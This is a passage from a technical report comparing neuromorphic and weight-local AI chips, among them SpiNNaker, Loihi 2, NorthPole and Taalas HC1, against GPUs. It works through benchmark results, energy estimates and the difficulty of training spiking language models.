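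| IBM INC-3000, 345 reconfigurable chips | 2022 | 28 nm | 4 times faster | 0.28 µJ |
| RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 5 nm | 3.7 times faster | 0.074 µJ |
| neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 28 nm | 20 times faster | 0.048 µJ |

SpiNNaker was slower than the V100 GPU in 2018, but overtook it about a year later with better software on the same chips, though it still used more energy. GPUs then improved about sevenfold in both speed and energy use between the V100 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

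The current leader is neuroAIx, a cluster of field-programmable gate arrays described in *neuroAIx-Framework* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2023). It is more than five times as fast as the RTX 4090 and uses a third less energy, even though its chips are made with a much older process. However, it uses 35 boards rather than a single graphics card, and these figures imply that it draws about 900 watts while running, compared with about 260 for the RTX 4090.

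The dedicated hardware's speed comes largely from communication. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and GeNN has to launch four programs on the GPU at every step. Each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so the launches alone take 10 microseconds per step, which limits the simulation to about ten times real time. A GPU with more arithmetic units would face the same limit, but dedicated hardware with its own links between chips can avoid it.

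Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker's speed to rise with the square of the reduction in feature size, because a chip of the same area would hold that many more transistors. By this rule, a 5-nanometre SpiNNaker would run the model nearly 700 times faster than real time, which is probably far too optimistic. Moving from the original SpiNNaker to the 22-nanometre SpiNNaker2 should bring a 35-fold gain by the same rule, but they expect only about a tenfold gain in density and energy efficiency. With that gain, SpiNNaker2 would use 0.06 microjoules per event, only slightly less than the RTX 4090.

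The benchmark also has a loophole that lets a program greatly reduce memory traffic by generating connections from random numbers instead of storing them. This works because the accuracy checks barely depend on individual synaptic weights. A network that learns would have to store every weight, and Senk and colleagues ask researchers to declare when their system could not store them all.

BrainScaleS is missing from the table because only a reduced version of the model fits on it. That version runs 10,000 times faster than biology and uses 12 nanojoules per synaptic event, a sixth of the RTX 4090's figure. The comparison is unequal, however, because the network is smaller.

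### Small spiking networks

The largest ratios come from very small networks. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) compares SpiNNaker2 with a consumer CPU and GPU on the same spiking simulation. SpiNNaker2 used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules, while the GPU used 15 to 18 joules, roughly 20,000 to 60,000 times as much. Each simulation step was also 100 to 1,000 times faster on SpiNNaker2.

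But the CPUs in the test needed only 2.1 to 2.6 joules, so they were a better conventional choice for this task than the GPU. A network this small leaves most of a GPU idle but still drawing power. The neuromorphic chip's advantage also shrank when the measurements included transferring data to and from its board, and the CPU and GPU programs were not fully optimised. An advantage of thousands of times could remain even after a good deal of optimisation, so this is still strong evidence for using such chips in small devices that run continuously.

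*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports a larger simulation, based on the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. Loihi 2 ran it between 3 and 350 times faster than Brian 2, a widely used simulator for conventional computers. The paper suggests pairing neuromorphic chips with conventional ones for models with very active regions, because frequent spikes remove much of the benefit of skipping silent neurons. The speedup also depends on the baseline, and conventional simulations of the cortical model became several times faster within five years.

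Results for one neuromorphic chip don't carry over to another. In Yousefzadeh's comparison on a small fully connected network, SpiNNaker2 used 7.1 microjoules, an early version of the European research chip SENECA used 34, and Intel's first Loihi used 372. He also cites several studies in which ordinary CPUs and GPUs outperformed specialised chips because they were flexible enough to let programmers use better software.

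### Language models on Loihi 2

*Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) reports that SpiNNaker2 used less energy than an NVIDIA GPU when each handled one input at a time. The GPU tended to be more efficient at larger batch sizes because it could process a larger batch in the same time, whereas doubling the batch doubled SpiNNaker2's processing time. Later language-model tests show the same pattern.

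The best-known test used Intel's Loihi 2 and a model designed to suit it. *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024) describes a language model without ordinary matrix multiplication. Every weight in its main layers is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale factor, so the chip only adds, subtracts or skips each input. The model also replaces attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates after every token, so it needs no key-value cache and its speed does not depend on the length of the text.

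Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, put a language model with 370 million weights onto Loihi 2, with each of its 24 blocks occupying one chip. For comparison, they ran two ordinary language models, with 400 million and 500 million weights, on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a GPU module for robots and other small devices. They also list results for an H100.

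All the results below are for a batch size of one. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Hardware | Model | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: mJ per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: mJ per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, measured on 24 chips | MatMul-free, 370 million | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Loihi 2, scaled up from one chip | MatMul-free, 370 million | 59.4 | 70.8 | 11,637 | 3.4 |
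| Jetson Orin Nano | Qwen, 500 million | 12.6–15.4 | 785–1,200 | 627–3,861 | 4.4–17.9 |
| H100 | MatMul-free, 370 million | 13.2–13.5 | 9,800–10,100 | 11,400–84,600 | 0.9–6.1 |
| H100 | Transformer, 370 million | 20.9–22.9 | 5,500–8,200 | 21,600–60,500 | 3.8–11.3 |

The first two rows show why later papers quote different multiples for the same experiment. Abreu and colleagues measured the 24-chip system directly and report almost three times the Jetson's speed at about half the energy per token. A later revision of *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* reports four times the speed at a tenth of the energy. Its figures match the single-chip estimates of 71.3 tokens per second and 59 millijoules per token after each is made 20% worse to allow for communication between chips.

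Both papers date their tests to January 2025. The energy figures differ almost sixfold because the direct measurement implies about 17 watts for the whole system and the scaled-up estimate about 4. The measured twofold saving is the safer figure to use, although Abreu and colleagues expect further optimisation to bring the 24-chip system close to the estimate. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the tenfold figure without explaining how it was derived.

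Even the twofold saving comes from an unequal test. The Jetson ran 16-bit models, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. Accuracy differed more. The MatMul-free model averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 33%, compared with 51.1% for a Qwen model with 500 million weights. The Loihi 2 system also left out the layers that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, which would have needed about seven more chips.

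The comparison with the H100 is less informative than it looks because the GPU ran far below its memory-bandwidth limit. At 16 bits, the 370-million-weight model occupies 0.74 gigabytes, so the H100's bandwidth would allow about 4,500 tokens per second, but it produced at most 23, or 0.5% of that. Software overhead is the likely cause, and better code could change the result greatly.

Reading a long prompt is a fairer test of the hardware, because all the tokens are available at the start and the H100 can process them in parallel. Running the same MatMul-free model, the H100 used more energy per token than Loihi 2 on a 500-token text. On a 16,000-token text, which gave it more work to do in parallel, the H100 used about a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2 and was 13 times faster.

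The 24 Loihi 2 chips have a total of about 740 square millimetres of silicon, based on the chip area that Katti and colleagues list. That is nearly as much as an H100 has, but the H100's memory could hold more than 200 copies of the model at 8 bits per weight.

### IBM's NorthPole

NorthPole keeps weights beside its computing circuits but does not use spikes. The chip has a 16-by-16 grid of cores, each with its own memory, arithmetic and communication circuits. Together the cores have 192 megabytes of memory, and another 32 megabytes hold data entering and leaving the chip. Once the weights are loaded, a chip exchanges only the inputs and outputs of its part of the network. Its cores can read their memory at a combined 13 terabytes a second, about four times the H100's rate, even though NorthPole uses an older 12-nanometre process.

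IBM's first published test of its NorthPole chip, in *Science* in 2023, used ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into classes. NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made on a comparable 12-nanometre process, and responded 22 times faster. Matching the process makes this a good test of the design, but it is less useful for choosing hardware because NVIDIA was already selling the much newer H100. ResNet-50 also has only about 25 million weights, so it fits on one NorthPole chip.

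Language models need many chips. DeBole and colleagues split a model into successive pieces and placed each piece on its own card, so a token passes from card to card. A server with 16 cards ran a model with 3 billion weights for 28 users at a total of 28,356 tokens a second, so each user received a token about every millisecond. The model used 4-bit numbers throughout, and fine-tuning kept its accuracy close to the original's.

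An 8-billion-weight model needs 84 cards and gives each of its 28 users a token every 2.8 milliseconds. Three copies fill most of a rack and produce about 30,000 tokens a second, or 1 joule per token at the rack's 30 kilowatts. The same rack can run 18 copies of the smaller model and would use about 0.06 joules per token. The larger model uses about 17 times as much energy per token, though it has less than three times as many weights.

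Part of this increase comes from higher precision, since the larger model uses 8-bit signals and caches. Idle hardware probably accounts for much of the rest. The model runs as a pipeline of about 81 stages, but 28 users can keep at most 28 of them busy at once. More users would keep more stages busy, but their key-value caches also have to fit into the chips' memory.

A rough calculation shows what a GPU could do with the same job. An 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits occupies 4 gigabytes. If its caches are like Llama 3 8B's, 28 conversations of 2,048 tokens add about 3.8 gigabytes at 8 bits. An H100 would need at least

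$$\frac{7.8 \times 10^{9}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}} \approx 2.3 \text{ milliseconds}$$

to read everything once and give each user a token. That is slightly faster than NorthPole, on 700 watts plus the power of the host computer, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a third of the rack. Real software would fall short of this limit, perhaps by several times, and the H100 would then be slower than NorthPole. It could still use less energy per token. NorthPole's advantage on models of this size is therefore quick responses, and its advantage in energy is much less certain than on ResNet-50.

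### Efficiency ratings

Katti and colleagues compare chips by their rated operations per joule (equivalently, operations per second per watt). Their table lists 15 trillion for Loihi 2, 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker2 and 5.65 trillion for the H100 GPU. Loihi 2 appears to be 2.7 times as efficient as the H100.

The H100's entry uses its advertised rate, which counts operations skipped because they involve zeros. Without those skipped operations, the H100's rate is 2.83 trillion operations per joule, and Loihi 2's apparent advantage rises to 5.3 times.

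Loihi 2's entry seems to rely even more heavily on skipped operations. The table lists each chip at 33.9 trillion operations a second, so the 1,152 chips in Hala Point would do about 39,000 trillion. Intel rates the whole machine at just over 380 trillion 8-bit synaptic operations a second. Even if each of these counts as two operations, Intel's figure is about 50 times lower. The table's figure most likely includes operations that the chip skips because a weight or signal is zero.

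At Intel's synaptic rate and Hala Point's maximum power of 2,600 watts, Loihi 2 does about 0.29 trillion operations per joule, about a tenth of the H100's peak without skipping. Loihi 2 would therefore have to skip more than about nine-tenths of the work to use less energy than a fully occupied H100. Spiking networks can be that sparse, but in the MatMul-free language model only about 35% of the weights were zero.

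Peak ratings also leave out the time a chip spends waiting for data, its host's power use and the accuracy of the result. If we count two operations per weight, Loihi 2 did about 0.2 trillion operations per joule when reading a prompt in the language-model test, 1/75 of its rating, and about 0.002 trillion when writing. The H100 reached about 0.8 trillion when reading the longest text, more than half its 16-bit peak, but fell below 0.0002 trillion when writing. The ratings therefore don't predict which chip will use less energy on a given task.

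### From small models to frontier models

The measured advantages over GPUs depend on small batches, which frontier AI companies can mostly avoid. An exception is running a single conversation at high speed, because each token can be generated only after the one before it. Hardware that reads its weights locally could be valuable for this, even if it used somewhat more energy.

Model size is the harder obstacle. OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights needs 440 NorthPole cards in 28 servers, according to DeBole and colleagues. At 4 bits per weight, those weights would take up 60 gigabytes and fit in the memory of one H100. At the same number of weights per card, a model with a trillion weights would need about 3,700 NorthPole cards. The language-model test on Loihi 2 used 15 million weights per chip. At that density, a trillion-weight model would need about 65,000 chips, or 56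 machines the size of Hala Point.

As with the 8-billion-weight model on NorthPole, most of these chips would be idle unless many users shared them. Faster links and denser memory could help, as could a newer manufacturing process for NorthPole in particular. Katti and colleagues nevertheless think neuromorphic inference chips are unlikely to be installed in racks beside NVIDIA's GPUs soon, because the chips lack the necessary hardware, software and support for batches. They expect the chips to be used first in robots, sensors and other low-power devices.

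## Experiments in training networks for brain-like hardware

The language models that ran on Loihi 2 and NorthPole were trained on conventional processors, as were the largest spiking language models, including one with 76 billion weights. Backpropagation, the standard training method, is poorly suited to neuromorphic chips, and the learning rules that suit them better have so far produced much smaller networks.

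### What backpropagation demands of a machine

Take a chain of two units. The input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the first unit outputs 1. The second weight is 3, so the second unit outputs 3. If the correct answer is 2, the output is too high by 1. Taking the error *E* as half the square of this difference, backpropagation works out how strongly each weight affects it:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = 1 \times 1 = 1 \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = 1 \times 3 \times 2 = 6$$

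Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

The result for the second weight uses the first unit's output, and the result for the first weight uses the original input, so the machine has to store both until the error comes back. In Llama 3 8B, each of the 32 layers passes on 4,096 numbers per token, and at 16 bits each, those numbers alone take up 262 kilobytes per token. Even with no weights on the chip, NorthPole's 192 megabytes of core memory would hold them for only about 730 tokens, while a training batch can contain millions.

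Calculating the result for the first weight also requires the second weight, 3, because the error travels backwards through the same connection. SpiNNaker looks up weights by the neuron that sent the spike, so sending errors the other way would require a second index or a second copy of the weights. A resistive crossbar suits this better because current can flow through each device in either direction. But it would need input circuits and converters on both sets of wires, and like other analog memories, it lacks the precision to record backpropagation's small weight updates reliably.

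Some of these demands can be relaxed. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) reviews several alternatives, including feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights. If the random weight in the example were 1.2, the result for the first weight would be 2.4 instead of 6, too small but with the right sign. A negative random weight would at first push the first weight the wrong way, but in practice the forward weights tend to adjust until the feedback becomes useful. Another method, sign symmetry, keeps only the sign of the forward weight. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it has performed nearly as well as backpropagation in some cases.

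A machine therefore probably doesn't need exact copies of its weights for the backward pass. But both methods still need an error from the network's output and a record of earlier activity. Etter concludes that backpropagation, which Bostrom once doubted would scale, still gives the best results.

### Why spikes break the gradient

Suppose a spiking neuron has a threshold of 1 and receives an input of 2 through a weight of 0.4. Its voltage is 0.8, so it outputs 0, but the correct output is 1. Raising the weight to 0.41 raises the voltage to 0.82, and the output is still 0. Because a small change in the weight doesn't affect the error, the gradient is zero and backpropagation doesn't change the weight. At the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1, so the slope is infinite and backpropagation can't use it either.

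A surrogate gradient keeps the all-or-nothing spike when the network runs, but substitutes a smooth slope when the error travels backwards. One simple choice is

$$\frac{dS}{dV} \approx \max(0,\; 1 - |V - 1|)$$

where *S* is the output and *V* is the voltage. At 0.8 volts the slope is 0.8. The output is too low by 1, so the gradient for the weight is −1 × 0.8 × 2 = −1.6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.56, the voltage becomes 1.12, and the neuron fires.

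The substitute slope is useful but inaccurate, and its errors can build up over many layers. This particular formula also gives no gradient to a neuron whose voltage is zero or below, so that neuron can't learn to fire.

Spiking networks are also harder to train because they run over many time steps. A spiking neuron's voltage depends on its earlier inputs, so training requires storing a record of every time step and sending the error back through all of them. Eight steps need roughly eight times as much storage as one. The steps also have to run in order, while GPUs work best on calculations that can run at the same time. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write in *SpikingBrain2.0* that these problems make ordinary spiking neurons poorly suited to large-scale training.

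Spiking language models trained this way are therefore small. Patel and Singh describe SpikeGPT as the first fully spiking model that generates text. It replaces attention with a simpler running memory, and its two versions have 46 million and 216 million weights. On suitable neuromorphic hardware, it is estimated to use about a fifth as much energy as a conventional model. The MatMul-free model that ran on Loihi 2 was also trained from scratch on GPUs and is still small, at 370 million weights.

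### Converting a trained model

Conversion avoids the problem by training an ordinary network and then converting it to a spiking one. A unit in an ordinary network outputs a number, and a spiking unit can send the same number as a count of spikes. The receiving unit adds the connection's weight to its total once per spike, so three spikes have the same effect as multiplying the weight by 3. The result is exact apart from rounding, but sending a 4-bit value can take 15 time steps, and each extra bit of precision roughly doubles that.

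Xu and colleagues reduced the number of spikes in their converted model, SDLLM. With values from 0 to 15, one group of layers in Llama 2 7B sent an average of 7.52 spikes per value. Allowing negative spikes as well as positive ones let them centre the common values on zero. This cut the average to 1.78 spikes and the number of steps from 15 to 8.

The basic method needs no further training and works well on easy tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with 4-bit weights unless stated otherwise.

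| Model and test | Original | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps, 6-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, six question-answering tests | 70.4 | 66.4 | 68.8 | — |
| Qwen2.5 14B, same tests | 77.3 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 48.6 | 18.8 | 31.8 | 46.6 |

The mathematics results are much worse because each answer requires a long chain of steps, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong. Recovering most of the lost accuracy takes 32 time steps. Xu and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 8B then uses 4.58 joules on their standard workload, the same as a conventional 4-bit version.

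At 8 steps they estimate a sixfold energy saving over conventional 4-bit models. This is a calculation, and it looks generous. A conventional network does one multiply-add per weight. SDLLM replaces it with an average of about 1.7 additions, each of which they count as half an operation because a spike carries fewer bits than a 4-bit number. They then charge 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 4.6 for a multiply-add, figures for 32-bit arithmetic on old 45-nanometre chips:

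$$1.73 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.9}{4.6} \approx \frac{1}{5.9}$$

The half and the lower energy both account for addition being simpler than multiplication, so the estimate arguably includes the same saving twice. Without the half, the saving would be about threefold. Even that is probably too high, since a 4-bit multiplication uses far less energy than a 32-bit one, and the estimate leaves out the energy needed to move data. The paper's headline saving of up to 13 times matches a version with even fewer spikes, but only for the layers that prepare attention's inputs. That version's average score was 60.4.

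### SpikingBrain and its successor

*SpikingBrain* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes the 76-billion-weight model and a smaller one with 7 billion weights. The larger model is a mixture of experts that uses about 12 billion weights for each token. Its designers adapted existing models and continued training them on hundreds of GPUs made by the Chinese company MetaX. They report matching many open models with less than 2% of the usual training data, but this figure covers only the continued training. Most of the models' knowledge came from their original training, which used far more text.

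The second version has 5 billion weights and started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Pan and colleagues continued its training on 14 billion tokens, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3 70B was trained on. Training the language model took 4,656 A100 GPU-hours, equivalent to about six days on 32 of these GPUs. On general tests, it averaged more than 95% of Qwen3-4B's performance.

It is best known for beginning to answer a 4-million-token prompt 10 times sooner than the original. This speedup, measured on GPUs, comes from a redesigned attention step. Three-quarters of the attention layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, and the rest look up only selected blocks. The redesign doesn't require spikes, so conventional models can use the same idea.

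Spikes matter only in a separate version of the model for neuromorphic chips. About 64% of the positions in its spike sequences are empty, and switching to this format lowered performance by only 0.69%. In a circuit simulation, the spiking design took up 70.6% less area than an ordinary 8-bit design and used 46.5% less power at 500 megahertz. This estimate is more credible than Xu and colleagues' because it is based on a simulated circuit, and the energy saving is much smaller.

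These models are also less brain-like than their name suggests. Their designers removed most of the neuron's time-dependent behaviour to make training practical. The network trains with rounded numbers, which become spikes only when it runs after training. It is close to an ordinary low-precision model that sends its numbers as spikes.

### A diffusion model with spikes

Most language models generate one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks and fills it in over several steps. In *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Wu, Ruah and colleagues converted a diffusion model with about 250 million weights, then fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on German-to-English translation. The model's 28-layer encoder processes the text so far once per block, and its 4-layer decoder fills in the blanks.

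In one experiment, each of eight time steps had a different value, as in a binary number, to avoid long spike counts. A spike in the first step counts as 1, in the second as 2, in the third as 4, and so on. The receiving circuit has to do a little more than add, but eight steps can represent numbers up to 255 instead of only up to 8.

A chip can skip reading an input's weights only if that input sends no spike in any step. If 90% of positions are empty and spikes are independent, the chance that all eight steps are empty is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For a block of four tokens, which has 32 steps, the chance falls to 0.9³², or 3%. The block still reduces memory traffic because the chip reads the weights once for all four tokens. This averages about 24% of the weights per token, compared with 57% without blocks.

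The saving in arithmetic depends only on how many positions are empty. The network can do an addition at each of the eight steps, so it does fewer operations than an ordinary network only if more than seven-eighths of the positions are empty.

Wu and colleagues ran the model on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small GPU computer, to count the spikes and measure translation quality, which dropped slightly. They then calculated speed and energy for a hypothetical chip. They assumed that it could read its own memory using 0.5 picojoules per bit, one-twentieth of the 10 they assumed for a GPU-like system with separate memory. Under these assumptions, spikes and block generation worked better together than either did alone. The team left tests on neuromorphic hardware for later.

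| Model | Weights | Training | Result against a conventional model | Test on a neuromorphic chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeGPT | 216 million | Spiking from the start | — | None; energy estimated |
| MatMul-free | 370 million | From scratch on GPUs | 39.6%, against 51.1% for a 500-million-weight Qwen | Speed and energy measured on Loihi 2 |
| SpikingBrain | 76 billion | Converted, then trained further | Similar to many open models | None |
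| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | Converted, then trained further | Over 95% of Qwen3-4B | None; circuits simulated |
| SDLLM | 14 billion | Converted | 76.2%, against 77.3%, at 16 steps | None; energy calculated |
| Diffusion model | 250 million | Converted, then fine-tuned | Slightly worse translation | None; speed and energy calculated |

So many of the figures are estimates partly because the chips are hard to get. *SpikeToken* (2026), which describes how to split text into tokens with spikes, says its authors had no access to Loihi 2 or SpiNNaker2. It also argues that language models with billions of weights exceed the capacity of even the largest neuromorphic machines. That is true of a trillion-weight model but too strong for smaller ones. Darwin Monkey has more than 100 billion synapses, so by count alone it could hold the larger SpikingBrain model.

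### Learning on the chip

A chip that learned by itself would need learning rules that use information available at each synapse. Loihi and SpiNNaker can both run such rules, according to Katti and colleagues, but training on GPUs keeps a chip simpler and lets engineers use mature software.

One such rule, e-prop, stores a single number at each synapse, called an eligibility trace, instead of the neuron's whole history. The trace records how much the synapse has recently influenced its neuron. It rises when a spike arrives and then fades. If it fades by 10% per step, a spike from five steps ago still has 59% of its original effect on the trace. When an error signal reaches the neuron, each synapse's weight changes in proportion to the error times the trace. The memory needed no longer grows with the length of the recording, but the rule leaves out a spike's later effects through other neurons.

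Equilibrium propagation suits analog circuits that settle into a stable state by themselves. The circuit settles once with only the input applied, then again with its output nudged slightly towards the correct answer. Each connection compares the activity of its two ends in the two states. If the product of their activities is 0.30 the first time and 0.32 after a nudge of strength 0.1, the estimated gradient is

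$$\frac{0.32 - 0.30}{0.1} = 0.2$$

and the connection should grow stronger. The same circuit does both the running and the learning, so fixed differences between devices partly cancel. Random noise does not. If each reading had a random error of 5%, the error in the difference would be about 0.02, as large as the difference itself. A stronger nudge would stand out better but give a less accurate gradient. The standard version of the method also needs every connection to have the same strength in both directions.

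The BrainScaleS-2 chip learned *Pong* with a local learning rule, using at most 512 neurons. This is good evidence that on-chip learning can work for a small task, and such learning could be very useful for robots that have to adapt to their surroundings. But published demonstrations of local rules have used networks that are tiny compared with a language model. Training a network to predict the next token requires finding which of its billions of weights contributed to an error many layers away, and backpropagation does this through a computationally intensive backward pass.

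### Un-0 and the missing chip

The American startup Unconventional AI starts from the physics of a circuit and trains a network to fit it. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) presents an image generator made of simulated oscillators. Each one has a phase, an angle that keeps turning like the hand of a clock, and pulls on the phases of the others. The phase *θ<sub>i</sub>* of oscillator *i* changes at the rate

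$$\dot{\theta}_i = \omega_i + \sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

where *ω<sub>i</sub>* is its natural speed and *K<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the pull from oscillator *j*. With positive values of *K*, two similar oscillators fall into step, and with negative ones they settle into opposition. Training adjusts the speeds and the pulls.

To make an image, the program starts a large pool of oscillators at random phases. A smaller group, set to phases that represent a class such as "volcano", pulls the pool towards a pattern. After a fixed time, the program reads all the phases, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

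Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images; lower scores are better. On ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, Un-0 scored 8.41 with 6,656 oscillators and 6.74 with 16,384, according to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*. If every pair of oscillators has its own connection, the larger version has about six times as many connections and scores one-fifth lower.

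The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* calls Un-0's images comparable to those of Stable Diffusion, a leading image generator. The company itself claimed less, comparing Un-0 with the first versions of established types of generator and acknowledging that current versions produce better images with fewer weights.

Naveen Rao, the founder of Unconventional AI, told TechCrunch that the approach could cut power use by a factor of a thousand. The company gives the same figure in a recruiting presentation as a goal for the next five years. It had not built a chip when it released Un-0, and it measured image quality in a simulation on conventional hardware. A simulation of this kind does not measure the energy a physical circuit would use, so it can't establish the claim in the company's announcement that Un-0 "validates that modern AI workloads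 can run more efficiently on physical substrates".

The thousandfold target is very demanding for the system as a whole. If the decoder stayed on a GPU and used 1% of the energy of a conventional generator, the total saving would be at most 100-fold, however efficient the oscillators were. The wiring is also difficult, because connecting every pair among 16,384 oscillators takes about 268 million adjustable connections, 64 times the number of weights on a HERMES chip. Real oscillators would also vary in speed, so the trained values might need adjusting for each chip.

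*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) points out that using a separate control group requires reprogramming its connections for each class. The paper's design keeps the connections fixed and changes one setting per oscillator, which would be easier to build.

### Hardware that only runs models

Supporters of this hardware can reply that it doesn't need to train models to be useful. Running models also takes a large share of computing, and reinforcement learning generates much of its training data that way.

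Training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it. Inference therefore uses more operations in total than training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3 70B, that is 45 trillion tokens. A service handling a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in 45 days, so efficient inference hardware could save a great deal of energy on popular models.

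In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the model learns from every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but a much larger share of the time, because memory bandwidth keeps GPUs far below their peak speed when they generate text. With a full batch of 4,000-token conversations, an H100 running an 8-billion-weight model can generate a token about every 180 microseconds. Learning from a token takes about 50 microseconds at the chip's 16-bit peak, or 120 at a more realistic 40% of peak, so generation would take about 60% to 80% of the total time.

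That is a strong reason to want better inference chips, but it also limits what they can achieve. Even if generation took no time, the whole process would be at most about five times faster, and the remaining work would still need GPUs.

The model also changes throughout reinforcement learning, so the inference chips need new weights repeatedly. Digital chips with ordinary memory can be updated this way, but a chip with permanent weights can't, and flash could wear out during a long run. The copy on the chip must also behave like the model in training. At eight time steps, the converted Llama 3 8B solved 19% of the mathematics problems, compared with 49% for the original, so many of its attempts would contain mistakes that the original would not make.

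## Commercial chips built around neural networks

NVIDIA and AMD, the two leading GPU makers, have both recently bought technology for chips that run trained neural networks but do not train them. These chips store the weights beside or inside the circuits that use them, the feature of the neural-network hardware proposal that has had the most commercial success. The chips are digital and do not use spikes, and both companies intend them to work alongside GPUs.

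### A chip with one model built in

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, announced its first chip, HC1, in February 2026. HC1 runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, because the model's 8 billion weights are built into the chip's circuits. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), HC1 is made with a 6-nanometre process and has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area a factory can print as one chip.

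The chip stores its weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are fixed when the factory prints the chip's wiring. Ljubisa Bajic, the company's chief executive, told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and does the multiplication for it. He called the circuit fully digital but would not explain how it works. SRAM on the same chip holds data that change, such as the key-value cache.

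HC1 therefore comes very close to a full neural layout, with a place in the hardware for every weight. It fits about 10 million weights into each square millimetre, twice as many as the flash chip from IBM and Micron, and has no analog errors. Such a layout leaves hardware idle, since at 17,000 tokens a second each weight is used for one multiply-add every 59 microseconds. The whole chip does about 270 trillion operations a second, a seventh of an H100's 8-bit peak, but an H100 serving one user is idle nearly all the time while weights load.

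The figure of 17,000 tokens a second for one user comes from Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. The test used about 1,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of output. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* lists rival systems running the same model:

| System | Tokens per second for each user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | About 17,000 | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
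| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| NVIDIA H200 GPU | About 230 | NVIDIA |

Outsiders have checked the speed only through Taalas's public chatbot. It generated almost 16,000 tokens a second for heise online. CNX Software, a hardware news site, reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions, including an outline of a 14-chapter book in 0.064 seconds. CNX Software's readings came from the chatbot's own counter, but users can see that the text appears almost at once. Website visitors cannot check the power figures.

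HC1's speed comes partly from its low-precision weights, which mix 3-bit and 6-bit values. Bajic acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse than a GPU's. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter by a contractor who evaluated models for the company, reports a clear effect on quality. A GPU can also run faster with lower-precision weights. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second from memory, which allows up to 300 tokens a second with 16-bit weights and 1,200 with 4-bit ones. NVIDIA's figure of 230 looks like a 16-bit result, so HC1's 73-fold lead could shrink to about 14-fold against a 4-bit version running at the H200's memory limit.

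### Energy with one user and with many

Bajic told The Next Platform that an HC1 card uses about 200 watts. Each token takes about 16 billion operations, so the energy per operation is

$$\frac{200}{17{,}000 \times 16 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.7 \text{ picojoules}$$

An H200 serving one user at 233 tokens a second on its rated 700 watts uses about 190 picojoules by the same calculation, more than 250 times as much. It may draw less than its rated power while it waits for memory, but the difference would still be very large.

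Batching removes most of it. The table assumes 8-bit weights and that each GPU's memory is filled with conversations of about 2,000 tokens. The H100 and Rubin speeds are the maximum their memory bandwidth allows, so real software would be slower.

| Hardware | Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, company figures | 1 | 17,000 | 17,000 | 12 mJ |
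| H200, NVIDIA's speed | 1 | 233 | 233 | 3,000 mJ |
| H100, full memory | 268 | 42 | 11,200 | 62 mJ |
| Rubin, full memory | 1,043 | 76 | 80,000 | 23 mJ |

HC1's energy advantage falls from about 250-fold to fivefold over a fully loaded H100, and to about twofold over a fully loaded Rubin, which uses a much newer manufacturing process. HC1 might do better if it can also serve several users at once without slowing down. Counting the host computer reduces the advantage slightly, since a server with ten cards uses 2,500 watts, or 15 millijoules per token. These factors barely affect HC1's speed advantage for each user. A person reading a chatbot's reply doesn't need 17,000 tokens a second, but at that speed a model that reasons at length before answering could finish in a second instead of several minutes.

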